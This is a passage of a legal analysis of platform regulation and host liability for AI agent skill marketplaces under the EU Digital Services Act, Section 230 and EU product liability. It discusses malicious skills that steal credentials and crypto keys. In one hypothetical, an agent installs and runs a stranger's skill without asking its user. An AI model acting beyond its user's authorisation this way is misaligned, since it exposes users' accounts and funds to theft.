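
In Case B, the registry comes closer to being a platform for consumer sales, because the skill is useless without an account for the company's service. Opening that account creates a contract, but the customer concludes it on the company's own website. The registry only led the customer there, so it is probably not such a platform.

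The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) counts app stores as online marketplaces. App stores offer many free apps, but they also process payments, which ClawHub does not. The test for the marketplace tier is whether a platform "allows" consumers to conclude contracts with traders, so a registry that introduced paid skills could enter it even if nearly all its listings stayed free.

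### Ten staff and 45 million users

Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises from nearly all the duties of online platforms, and Article 29 exempts them from the rules on consumer sales. The size test comes from the Commission's Recommendation 2003/361, which defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and either annual turnover or a balance sheet total of at most €10 million. The non-profit in case D, with about ten staff, meets the staff limit.

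The recommendation does not explain how to count donations. Turnover normally means income from selling goods and services, so ordinary gifts probably don't count towards it. Unspent gifts appear on the balance sheet, but an enterprise needs to stay under only one of the two financial limits. If a foundation received €30 million, kept it in the bank and sold nothing, it would exceed the balance sheet limit but still be small because it had no turnover.

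If an authority treated donations as turnover, the same foundation would exceed both limits. It would still not lose the exemption at once, because an enterprise normally changes status only after exceeding the limits two years in a row, and Article 19 then continues the exemption for another 12 months.

A donor's size matters only if the donor also owns or controls part of the organisation. OpenAI's gifts to the OpenClaw Foundation therefore do not make the Foundation large. If OpenAI controlled the Foundation, OpenAI's staff and turnover would count too, and the Foundation would lose the exemption.

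A charity that runs a free registry probably counts as an "enterprise", which the recommendation defines as an entity engaged in economic activity. A strict reader might disagree, but that reading would oddly give a ten-person charity more duties than a ten-person company. Also, if running a free registry were not an economic activity, the registry would hardly be a service "normally provided for remuneration", and the Act would not apply to it.

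The exemption ends when the Commission designates a service as a very large online platform. A registry with ten staff and 44 million EU users would need little more than contact points, a representative, clear terms, a channel for notices and a way to send statements of reasons. At 45 million users, the Commission could designate it, and the registry would then have four months to comply with every duty in the table that applies to its kind of service. Ten people could not easily run a complaints system on that scale, prepare a risk assessment and work with auditors while maintaining the registry.

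Article 43 caps the supervision fee at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide annual net income, so a charity that spends what it receives should owe little or nothing. Fines are capped at 6% of worldwide annual turnover, so they would also be close to zero for a charity that sells nothing. Daily penalties are the more credible threat, because the Act allows authorities to base them on income rather than turnover. Wikipedia is in the top tier and is run by a non-profit, but that non-profit, the Wikimedia Foundation, has several hundred staff.

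### Who counts as a user

The Act counts "active recipients" rather than registered users or downloads. Under Article 3(p), a recipient is active if they have "engaged with an online platform" by asking it to host information, as a skill's publisher does, or by being "exposed to information hosted by the online platform" through its "online interface".

Under Recital 77, exposure to content includes "viewing it or listening to it" and does not require people to click, comment or buy. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), which is not binding, counts even someone who scrolls past search results without logging in. A person who looks at ten skills on a marketplace and installs none is therefore an active recipient.

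A platform should count each user only once, if possible, even if they use several devices. It can leave out "automated users such as bots or scrapers" if it can identify them without extra tracking. It should also leave out people who see its content only incidentally, through another service's links or search index. Someone who reads about a GitHub-hosted skill on another marketplace would not necessarily count as a GitHub user.

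These rules can produce very different totals for the same platform. Ten Thije and van Hoboken's *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* points out that a platform that refuses to track visitors may count everyone twice, once on their phone and once on their computer. It could then reach the threshold with only about 22.4 million people. The Act lets the Commission adopt binding rules on how to count, which would reduce the difference.

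A platform that cannot identify the relevant users may have to count all its users. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge by the online fashion retailer Zalando, which sells its own goods alongside those of other traders. Zalando could not tell which of its more than 83 million users had seen the other traders' listings, so the court allowed the Commission to assume that all of them had.

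### When an agent fetches the skill

Suppose a user in Lyon asks an OpenClaw agent to find and install a skill for managing a to-do list. The agent searches ClawHub from the command line, downloads todoist-cli and reports that it is ready. The user has never opened ClawHub's website and may not know it exists.

Only a natural or legal person can be a recipient, so the agent's user can be an active recipient but the agent can't. The user qualifies because using a service through a program is still using it. Use through the command line can count too, because Article 3(m) defines an online interface as "any software", including websites and applications, which easily covers an installer.

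It is less clear that the user has been "exposed" to anything, because only the model read the listing and the instructions, and the examples in recital 77 involve people seeing or hearing content. A registry could also argue that its visitor was automated, and it may leave automated visitors out of the count.

The better view is that this user counts as an active recipient. Someone who scrolls past a skill's title counts, so it would be strange to exclude someone whose computer now follows the skill's instructions. The Commission's guidance describes bots and scrapers as "inauthentic users", but this agent was carrying out a real person's request, so the comparison with bots is weak. If an agent found and installed a skill without being asked, the connection to the user would be weaker, although the skill would have the same access to their accounts.

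Even if such users should be included in principle, they are hard to count. One person may run several agents on several machines, and an agent may contact the registry every night to check for updates. A company could have a thousand employees whose agents all download skills through one IP address. The Act does not require the registry to track people. An honest operator could therefore publish a figure that is far too high or far too low, and an operator that wanted to stay below 45 million could plausibly justify excluding all command-line traffic.

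### How many users the marketplaces have

Similar services report user numbers well below the threshold. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reported that GitHub claimed 11 to 12 million monthly users in the EU in August 2023. GitHub publishes these numbers as ranges, according to the dataset *GitHub Transparency Report*. GitHub's smaller competitor GitLab reported about 2.14 million for December 2025, up from 1.73 million six months earlier. Unity's *Information on the Monthly Average Users in the EU* gives 84,500 for its Asset Store, where game developers get ready-made components.

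When Gorwa and Veale wrote, Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models, did not disclose a comparable figure. Its most popular models each showed 40 to 60 million downloads in the previous month, but the whole site had only about 18 million visits. Many of the downloads may have been automated requests from programs already using a model. Gorwa and Veale concluded that Hugging Face would probably be under the threshold if it linked downloads to distinct users.

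Skill registries have the same problem with downloads. The OpenClaw Foundation's figure of 4.5 million new agents a week does not help much either, because it is worldwide, counts agents rather than people and does not show how many of them use ClawHub.

A small operator is exempt from the tier of duties that includes publishing user numbers. But Article 24(3) applies even to small platforms, and it lets the Commission or a national regulator ask for the number and how the operator calculated it. The Commission can also use other available data. Until someone asks, a registry with few staff could pass 45 million users without the public finding out.

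### What happened on model marketplaces

Sites where people share AI models are the closest precedent for skill marketplaces. Gorwa and Veale studied three of them, Hugging Face, GitHub and the image-generation model site Civitai. They argue that models are hard to moderate because they are tools as well as content. A platform could judge a tool by what its developer intended, how people have actually misused it or what it could do. Intention is the easiest to assess because the developer usually describes it. To assess misuse, the platform has to watch what happens elsewhere, and to assess what a tool could do, it has to predict.

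Skills raise the same difficulty, because a skill that tests a network for weak passwords can help either the network's owner or an attacker. In 2021, GitHub removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email servers, and security researchers protested because they share such code to improve defences. After consulting them, GitHub adopted a narrower rule that focused on attackers using GitHub's servers to deliver malware. A rule that narrow might not have covered the ClawHavoc skills that sent users to malware on other websites.

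The study also shows that a small staff can struggle with one difficult case. In 2022 a researcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful forum, to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered it. The company's chief executive at first suggested that the model could stay with more warnings and without its one-click tools, but staff eventually blocked all access to it. Hugging Face later wrote detailed rules.

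Wrongful complaints can be expensive too. In 2020 the American recording industry asked GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos. GitHub took it down, restored it after getting legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar claims. GitHub can afford this because it belongs to Microsoft, but a ten-person foundation would be more tempted to remove a disputed skill and leave it down, even though the Act requires hosts to handle notices diligently.

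Gorwa and Veale thought that model marketplaces tend to fall below the Act's thresholds because models reach the public indirectly, through a small number of developers. This explanation fits skill marketplaces less well, because ordinary users install skills themselves or have an agent do it. A popular registry could eventually reach many more people than a site for developers, but its official user numbers could stay low if it doesn't count visits by agents.

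The duties below the top tier still matter. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face's policy commits it to out-of-court dispute settlement, which the Act requires of online platforms but not of ordinary hosts. In *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, Brandstätter (2026) reported in July that the Commission was examining claims that Hugging Face gives access to tools for making sexual images of children and of people who have not consented.

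### ChatGPT and OpenAI's directory

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category with nearly the same duties as very large online platforms. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that it was the first generative AI service in the top tier. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), and must comply by around the end of 2026.

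ChatGPT composes answers instead of only listing links, so it does not look much like a traditional search engine. In February 2026, the Verfassungsblog article *Searching for Answers* argued that the law should treat the service according to what it does for its users. The Commission later reached the same result.

The designation probably does not cover OpenAI's directory of plugins and skills. Under recital 15, each set of duties applies only to the services within its scope, and recital 77 requires a separate user count for each service. ChatGPT's search function finds information on the web, while the directory stores outside developers' plugins and offers them to the public, which makes it an online platform. The directory would need 45 million EU users of its own to enter the top tier.

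The threshold of 45 million is only about 28% of the number OpenAI declared for ChatGPT, and people count toward it as soon as they see a listing. If ChatGPT began to show suggested plugins next to ordinary answers, the directory could reach the threshold quickly. OpenAI would then need to know which users had seen the suggestions, because otherwise the Zalando judgment might allow the Commission to count all ChatGPT users. Ten Thije and van Hoboken warn that a company could instead divide its product into several services to keep some of them below the threshold.

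The directory could also matter to ChatGPT's risk assessment. Article 34 requires the provider to examine risks from the design of its service and "related systems". If a plugin from the directory can change what ChatGPT finds or how it answers, OpenAI would find it hard to leave the directory out. But OpenAI would only have to consider how plugins affect the search service, and the plugins' publishers would not gain the rights they would have on a very large platform. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be answered only through the Commission's supervision.

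### What the Commission expected from Temu

On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million. It was the second fine under the Act and the largest so far, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* (2026). The first was a €120 million fine for the social network X in December 2025.

The Commission penalised Temu for a poor risk assessment, not for any particular sale. Europe Direct's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service. The Commission had much better evidence. Its investigators used an independent organisation's test purchases on Temu and data from customs authorities, according to its press release (European Commission, 2026).

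A very large skill marketplace would need the same kind of evidence. It would have to find out how many malicious skills were on its own site, how many people had installed them and how long they had stayed up. Citing research showing that well under 1% of skills are malicious in ordinary times would not be enough. The equivalent of a test purchase would be to run a sample of skills in a sealed environment, as Liu and colleagues did. Publishing the results would also help fill the gap in knowledge about installs and losses.

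Temu had until 28 August to submit a plan for correcting the breach. It called the fine "disproportionate" and said the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems, according to NTD's *EU Fines Temu $232 Million*. By Temu's account, about two years passed between the assessment and the fine. Attackers on ClawHub published hundreds of skills within days, so an annual assessment is better for checking whether a marketplace is prepared for such a campaign than for stopping one.

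### The five cases under the Digital Services Act

The hobbyist in case A has no duties under these tiers, which regulate services rather than the people who publish on them. If a scanner wrongly blocks the skill, the Act requires the registry to explain why. On a large company's marketplace, the hobbyist can then use the internal complaints system, but a small registry doesn't have to offer one.

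The company in case B also has few duties of its own. A platform for consumer sales would have to verify the company's identity, but a free registry probably would not have to. From December 2027, a security flaw in the company's scripts could make the listing illegal content, and anyone could report the listing.

The anonymous seller in case C is probably a trader. A website that lets the seller offer the skill to consumers must collect proof of the seller's identity and show buyers the seller's name and contact details. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, this rule applies equally to scripts and plain English, so the seller could not avoid it by removing the code. But Article 29 exempts small websites, so a seller who wants to stay anonymous can look for an exempt one.

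The non-profit in case D runs an online platform but is exempt from most platform duties because it is small. It must still accept notices of illegal content, give reasons for removals and appoint a representative if it has no office in the EU. A registry with ten staff would have the same duties whether it had 50,000 users or 40 million.

The AI company in case E has the full duties of an online platform, however many people use its directory. If consumers can buy skills there, it must also check the traders, and OpenAI's existing identity checks would meet part of that duty. The top tier would apply only if the directory itself had 45 million EU users, even if the company's chatbot already has that many.

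## When a host is shielded from liability for what others publish

Regulators enforce the Digital Services Act's tiers, but a user who has lost money to a malicious skill wants compensation. The skill's publisher may be impossible to find, so the user's lawyer will then consider a claim against the marketplace. That claim must first overcome the host safe harbour, a rule that shields a service from liability for what its users publish. In the EU, this protection depends on what the host knew and how quickly it acted, while in the United States it mostly does not depend on either.

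### The European rule: knowledge and speed

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for content it stores for a user as long as it does not know that the content is illegal. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that finds out keeps its protection if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it. The Act gives no deadline in hours or days.

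The knowledge has to concern particular content. Anyone who runs an open registry knows that some of its skills are probably malicious, but under recital 22 this general awareness isn't enough. A notice about a particular skill gives the host the required knowledge if the notice meets Article 16's test.

A host that loses the exemption is liable only if the victim proves a claim under national law, for example that the host was careless and that this caused the loss. Suppose ClawHub had read JFrog's March report about the malicious skill that stayed online until mid-May. The delay in removing the skill would not help the claim of someone who installed it before the report, but someone who installed it in May would have a much better case.

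Article 8 prevents authorities from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store or to search for illegal activity. Article 7 lets a host search voluntarily and in good faith without losing its protection for that reason alone. A court can order the host to remove a particular skill even if the host owes no damages.

A host can also lose its protection if it stops being neutral. Recital 18 withholds the exemption from a service whose active role gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. The EU's Court of Justice applied this idea to online marketplaces in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011). eBay could remain neutral while charging sellers and setting the terms of its service, but not if it had promoted particular offers or helped sellers present them better.

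### The American rule: who provided the content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Most courts apply a three-part test. A state-law claim fails if the defendant provides or uses an online service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information came from someone else.

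Congress passed Section 230 in response to rulings that services which removed some offensive posts were liable for the ones they missed. Those rulings gave services a reason not to moderate at all.

A host's knowledge that material is harmful makes little difference to its protection. American common law traditionally treated a distributor, such as a bookshop, more leniently than a publisher, but could hold it liable for material it knew was defamatory. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Nelson and Berzon, 2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, confirmed that its case law no longer distinguishes distributors from publishers. A registry that ignored ten reports about a malicious skill would therefore generally have the same protection as one that received none.

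Section 230 has exceptions. It doesn't limit federal criminal law, so prosecutors could still charge an operator who knowingly helped to spread malware. It also doesn't cover intellectual property claims. For copyright, a separate American law protects hosts only if they remove material promptly after a proper notice. A registry therefore has a stronger legal reason to remove a skill that infringes copyright than one that steals cryptocurrency.

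### Diep v. Apple

The closest American case to a malicious skill concerns a fake app. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2022) summarizes the plaintiffs' allegations. Hadona Diep downloaded Toast Plus from Apple's App Store in March 2021, thinking it was a version of Toast Wallet, a real cryptocurrency app. She entered the private key that controlled her coins. Toast Plus passed such details to thieves, and she lost about $5,000. Ryumei Nagao had downloaded it three months earlier and lost about $500,000.

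The plaintiffs sued Apple on ten counts. In five, they blamed Apple under computer-crime, wiretapping and negligence law for approving the app and leaving it in the store. In two, they accused Apple of failing to keep users' personal data reasonably secure. The last three were claims under California and Maryland consumer protection law about Apple's own statements, such as its description of the App Store as "a safe and trusted place".

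The trial judge dismissed all the claims in September 2022. The plaintiffs had pointed to Apple's "rigorous vetting process" to suggest that it must have known about the fraud. The judge answered that reviewing apps and deciding which to offer is what a publisher does. The plaintiffs also invoked the exception for federal criminal law for their claims under the computer-crime statute, but that exception applies to prosecutions, not private lawsuits.

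In *Hadona Diep v. Apple, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit agreed on the first seven counts that authorising, monitoring and failing to remove an app were all "publication decisions". On the two data-security counts, it left open whether a duty to secure data could ever fall outside Section 230. These plaintiffs had not described any injury independent of Apple's role in monitoring apps.

The court revived the three consumer protection counts. Section 230 did not protect Apple's statements about the App Store's safety because Apple had written them itself. Apple's terms of service might limit its liability for negligence or breach of contract, but under the laws of both states a company can't disclaim liability for its own false or fraudulent statements.

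This was a narrow victory for Diep and Nagao. They had not explained why Apple's statements would mislead a reasonable consumer or how they had relied on them, so the court only allowed them to rewrite those counts. It expressed no view on whether they should win, and its opinion is unpublished and therefore not binding precedent. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things in its Latest Section 230*, criticised the court for reviving the claims at all. There is a real risk that plaintiffs will use this route to avoid Section 230, since almost every store operator makes some reassuring statement about safety. But the need to prove reliance on a particular false statement should stop most weak claims.

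### A skill that steals a wallet

Some of the skills on ClawHub in February 2026 stole private keys to cryptocurrency, as Toast Plus did. If a victim sued the registry for listing one of them, the reasoning in *Diep* would almost certainly defeat the claim. Courts have repeatedly treated app stores as online services within Section 230, and a registry works the same way. Listing the skill is a decision to publish something a third party wrote.

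Section 230 protects "information", and the victim could argue that a skill is instead a tool that acts on a computer. But Toast Plus was also working software, and the Ninth Circuit readily treated it as information. A skill written entirely in English fits that term even better. It is unclear whether such a skill is computer code, but that question, though important under the Cyber Resilience Act, makes no difference under Section 230.

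Diep typed her key into the fake app, but an agent may already have access to the wallet and can hand over the key without its user doing anything. The victim might therefore sue the company that designed the agent. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving and allegedly encouraged teenagers to speed. Section 230 didn't apply because the danger came from Snapchat's own feature, not from anything another user had posted. An agent that lets any new skill read a private key could be a similar danger, though the theft would still depend on a skill that someone else published.

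### Ranking and recommendations

Marketplaces do more than store skills. For example, they rank them, so a victim of a malicious skill could argue that the marketplace chose to show it to them.

The Ninth Circuit rejected this kind of argument on 28 April 2026 in *Doe v. Meta*. Two Rohingya women claimed that Facebook's 2009 algorithm had spread posts inciting violence against their community in Myanmar, because posts that angered people got more reactions. The court held that matching users with content is publishing, even when users haven't asked for it. It also found that Meta had not helped create the posts, since the algorithm treated them like any others that drew a reaction. A registry that lists its most downloaded skills first is in a stronger position than Meta was.

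But the judges were unhappy with the law they applied. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge Fletcher, would limit "publisher" to traditional activities, such as deciding whether to publish or withdraw something. Judge Nelson also thought the court had read Section 230 too broadly. In June, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026) reported that Meta opposed the plaintiffs' request for the full court to rehear the case.

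The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has already ruled the other way. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), it held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's "own expressive activity", so Section 230 did not protect them. It relied on a Supreme Court ruling that platforms make expressive choices when they arrange other people's content. A victim in Philadelphia might therefore be able to sue over a recommended skill when a victim in San Francisco could not. *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* (Forster, Parker and colleagues, 2026) and AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* both suggest that the dispute could lead to Supreme Court review.

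In the EU, a marketplace can recommend skills automatically with little risk of losing its liability shield. Under Recital 22 of the Digital Services Act, a host doesn't gain specific knowledge of illegal content merely by indexing it, offering a search function or recommending it according to users' preferences. The Court of Justice reached the same conclusion about YouTube in 2021. A "skill of the week" chosen by staff is riskier, because it resembles the promotion of particular offers in the eBay case, and because staff have presumably read the skill and may therefore know of any illegal content in it.

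### Verified labels

A marketplace is least protected from liability for its labels, because it writes them itself. One of the password-stealing skills that Unit 42 found in May had a "Pass" from ClawHub's audit. A user who installed it because of that label could rely on the second half of *Diep* and sue over the label instead of the listing.

ClawHub could answer that "Pass" means only that its scan found nothing, which was true. The defence would be stronger if the page explained the scan's limits next to the label. Anthropic's warning about the limits of its Enterprise scan makes it harder for a customer to claim that a pass misled them. A "Verified" badge with no explanation invites users to assume more than a clean scan.

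A specific promise is riskier than a vague one. In *Estate of Bride v. YOLO* (2024), the makers of an anonymous messaging app had promised to ban bullies and reveal their identities, but allegedly did neither. The Ninth Circuit let claims that the promise was false proceed, but rejected claims that the app's design was defective. A marketplace that promises to scan every skill before listing it should therefore do so.

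Article 6 doesn't protect a host's own labels either, since it covers only information that users provide. A platform on which consumers buy from traders also loses its protection from liability under consumer law if an average consumer would believe that the platform, or someone it controls, supplies the product. A paid skill with the marketplace's logo and no visible publisher might well create that impression, but a badge beside the real publisher's name probably doesn't.

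### The marketplace's own scanning

American marketplaces can scan skills without risking their protection from liability. Congress wrote Section 230 to encourage moderation, and the trial judge in *Diep* treated Apple's vetting of apps as protected activity even though it had failed.

European marketplaces can also scan for malware, and Article 7 protects them when they do. But under recital 22, a host's own investigations can give it knowledge of malware. If a member of staff confirms that a skill steals passwords, the host has to act.

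It's harder to say what a host knows when only software has flagged a skill. A victim could argue that a host shouldn't escape liability by leaving its scanner's results unread. The host could reply that most flags are wrong when malicious skills are rare, so a flag alone doesn't make illegality "apparent". But during a campaign like the one in February, most flags could be right, and a host that left them unread for weeks would have a poor defence. Whether a flag counts as knowledge should therefore depend on how reliable it was at the time.

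### Handling payments

A marketplace that takes money for skills may have less protection under Section 230 than a publisher of free text. On the same day as the first *Diep* ruling, another judge in the same court decided a case about casino-style games in Apple's App Store. *Section 230 Protect Apple's App Store from Claims Over Cryptocurrency Theft* (Goldman, 2022) explains that Section 230 blocked two of the plaintiffs' three theories, but not the one that treated the store as a bookmaker. Goldman thought Diep and Nagao might have been able to use this exception if Apple had processed payments for Toast Plus.

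The casino litigation reached the Ninth Circuit, where Apple (2026) filed its main brief in April. In July, the privacy group EPIC (2026) argued to the same court that Section 230 should block only claims that would create a "moderator's dilemma" by forcing a service either to remove too much or to stop moderating. On that view, Section 230 would allow a duty to stop taking commission on a skill after learning that it is a scam, because the marketplace could comply without checking every other listing.

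Section 230 does not always shield a host from rules about the transactions it processes. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a city forbid rental websites to process bookings for unlicensed homes, because the rule concerned transactions rather than listings. But a host does not lose protection merely because it makes money from what others publish. The Ninth Circuit has also held that checking third-party advertisers is publishing, even though Meta sold the advertising space. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Section 230* (Crouch, 2025), Amazon has successfully used Section 230 against claims that it promoted other sellers' misdescribed goods.

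A victim would have to show that the payment itself was unlawful or caused the loss. If someone pays $10 for a skill that then steals $5,000, the marketplace's part in the $10 payment has little to do with the theft. In the EU, *L'Oréal v eBay* supports a similar conclusion because a host can be paid and still be neutral.

### Rewriting a listing

Section 230 shields a marketplace from liability only for information provided by "another" provider, so a marketplace that helps create a harmful listing can lose its protection. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website required users seeking a home or a flatmate to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. The court held that the website had helped develop the potentially discriminatory answers, so it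 was not protected for them. It was still protected for what users wrote in an open text box.

Correcting spelling or shortening a description would not meet this test. Plaintiffs must also connect the service to the unlawful part of the content. For example, in March 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a case about scam investment adverts on Meta's platforms because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Meta co-created the adverts (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*).

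Automated summaries, such as the document ClawHub provides for each skill, are a harder case. If a summary described a wallet-stealing skill as a safe way to track investments, the victim could argue that the registry wrote the sentence that deceived them. The registry could reply that its software only repeated the publisher's lie, which is reasonable if the summary attributes the claim to the publisher but weak if the registry's own model added the word "safe". The result under Article 6 is much the same, because a sentence the host adds isn't information provided by a user, and a host that improves the presentation of an offer can lose its neutrality.

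### An agent that installs a skill unasked

Suppose a user asks an AI company's agent to organize their finances. The agent searches the company's marketplace, chooses an investment-tracking skill, and installs and runs it without asking the user. The skill steals the user's cryptocurrency.

The company would probably first cite *Doe v. Meta*, which treats even unrequested recommendations as publishing. It could add that Section 230 expressly covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes an agent. It could also argue that the theft would not have happened without the stranger's skill, just as there would have been no claim against Facebook without its users' posts.

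The user could reply that a person can ignore a recommendation, whereas this agent ran a stranger's instructions with access to the user's wallet. The Ninth Circuit looks at what a claimed duty would require the defendant to do. A duty to ask before installing a skill, or to run it first in a sandbox, would not require the company to remove or even read any listing. The user's claim therefore resembles *Lemmon* more than *Doe*, and the user has the better argument. Massachusetts's highest court took a similar approach in a case about Instagram in April 2026. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that the court allowed claims over features that allegedly cause addiction, because the harm came from the platform's design rather than users' posts.

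European law protects the company even less. Article 6 covers storing information for users, and running a skill on someone's computer isn't storage.

The marketplace keeps its protection if the agent belongs to someone else. When an OpenClaw agent on a user's laptop fetches a skill from ClawHub, ClawHub only supplies what the agent requested. Any claim about the decision to install the skill would have to be against whoever is responsible for the agent.

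### Russmedia and checks before publication

Data protection law can override the European safe harbour. An unknown user of publi24.ro, a Romanian classified-advertising site, posted a sexual advertisement that used a woman's image and personal data without her consent. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it. She sued and won, but lost on appeal because the court regarded Russmedia as a mere host, according to Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible*.

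The Court of Justice took a different view on 2 December 2025. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the operator is responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for personal data in the adverts it publishes. It must identify adverts with sensitive data, such as details of someone's health or sex life, before they go online. It must then check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is true, the operator must generally refuse the advert, and it must also take measures against copying, according to Mondaq.

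The CJEU ruled that Russmedia could not rely on the host exemption, which was then in the e-Commerce Directive. Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) notes that the exemption is now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act. Lawyers disagree about how new the ruling is. Wilson Sonsini's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) says it departs from long-standing case law and introduces strict monitoring before publication. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* says it consistently combines older principles and adds no fundamentally new one. Either way, the practical change is large, because a host that removes an advert within an hour can still be liable.

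The ruling would rarely help the victim of a malicious skill. A wallet-stealing skill usually contains no personal data when the marketplace publishes it. The theft happens later, on the user's computer, and the stolen data goes to the attacker.

The Russmedia ruling could matter for a skill that makes an agent imitate a real person, such as the publisher's former partner, and includes details of that person's health. A registry would have to find those details before publication, and malware scanners don't look for them. A free registry might argue that it differs from Russmedia, whose terms allowed it to reuse adverts for its own purposes. That argument is weaker for ClawHub, because the MIT-0 licence also lets the operator reuse every skill.

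### The cost of a shield that works late

Section 230 helps a small host most when it ends a case early. The Ninth Circuit made an early end less certain on 10 August 2026. *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (available on FindLaw), which concerns thousands of lawsuits accusing social media companies of harming young users, holds that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. A company that loses a Section 230 argument at the start of a case therefore has no automatic right to appeal immediately and may have to go through a trial first.

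Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that smaller services, unlike Meta, can't afford this and will remove lawful content when someone threatens to sue. Masnick and Beadon make the same objection in *section 230*, their collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, and also dispute the court's account of the law's history. Congress added the words "no cause of action may be brought" while finalising the law, which they take as proof that it wanted to prevent lawsuits as well as judgments. The court thought the words only reinforced the ban on liability.

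The practical effect is real but smaller than the critics suggest. A trial judge can still dismiss a case at the outset, as happened in *Diep*, and can give permission for an early appeal. A registry with ten staff is at risk mainly when the judge gets Section 230 wrong or the claim is a close one, as claims over labels, payments and agents all are.

### Repeal and reform in late 2026

Section 230 remains in force, and the courts have done more than Congress to narrow it. In December 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham and Richard Durbin introduced a bill that would repeal the section two years after becoming law, but it has not passed. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Durbin is retiring.

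A narrower proposal has a better chance of passing. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported on 17 November that a bill by Durbin and Senator Josh Hawley was part of a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill. The Durbin-Hawley bill would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. It would not help someone who lost money to a malicious skill. But it would make liability depend partly on what a platform knew, as European law does, and Congress could later apply that approach to malware.

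The Supreme Court could change the law sooner. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), it declined to decide how Section 230 applies to recommendations. In August 2026, Meta asked the Court to take two new cases. In the Nevada case, Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) concerns what it means to "treat" a service as a publisher. The other case is an appeal against the Massachusetts ruling on Instagram, according to MLex (2026). A decision for Meta could protect an AI company whose agent installs a bad skill, while a decision against it could expose even an ordinary registry to claims over how it ranks skills.

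### The five cases under the host safe harbours

The hobbyist in case A has no host protection for a skill they wrote. If they only copied a stranger's skill unchanged to their own account, they could rely on Section 230 in the US, which protects a "user" as well as a provider. California's Supreme Court applied it in 2006 to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. That protection matters on a registry whose licence encourages copying. The hobbyist could not claim similar protection in the EU, because they don't store content for anyone else.

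The company in case B wrote both the skill and the service behind it, so it has no protection for either. It may still be a host for the posts its customers store there.

The anonymous seller in case C has no protection but is hard to find, so it is more useful to sue the website that sells the skill. In the EU, a victim would need to show that the website had ignored an earlier warning or should have recognised the fraud. In the United States, the victim would have to base a claim on the payment or the website's own promises, and would probably lose if the website had only listed the skill and collected the money.

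The non-profit in case D is safe from most American damages claims, although one badly decided case could use up its budget. In the EU, it has to read the notices it receives promptly, because it can't defend itself by saying that a clear notice went unopened over a long weekend. If attackers planted hundreds of skills in a few days, the non-profit could receive more notices than ten people can check, and the EU's liability exemption has no special rule for small hosts.

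The AI company in case E can rely on *Diep* in the United States when it approves a malicious skill by mistake. Its review creates more risk in Europe. If a reviewer opened the file and saw an instruction to send the user's private key to a stranger, the company could hardly argue that the illegality wasn't apparent. Article 7 protects the company for reviewing the file, but not for approving the skill despite what the reviewer saw. The company's labels and agent are a risk in both places, because neither is someone else's content.

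## Who pays for a defective skill under EU product liability

A claim against a host usually depends on what the host knew or how careless it was. Under product liability, by contrast, the maker of a defective product has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this strict liability to software, whether it runs on a user's device or in the cloud, and names AI systems as an example. Lawyers disagreed about whether its 1985 predecessor covered software, as Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

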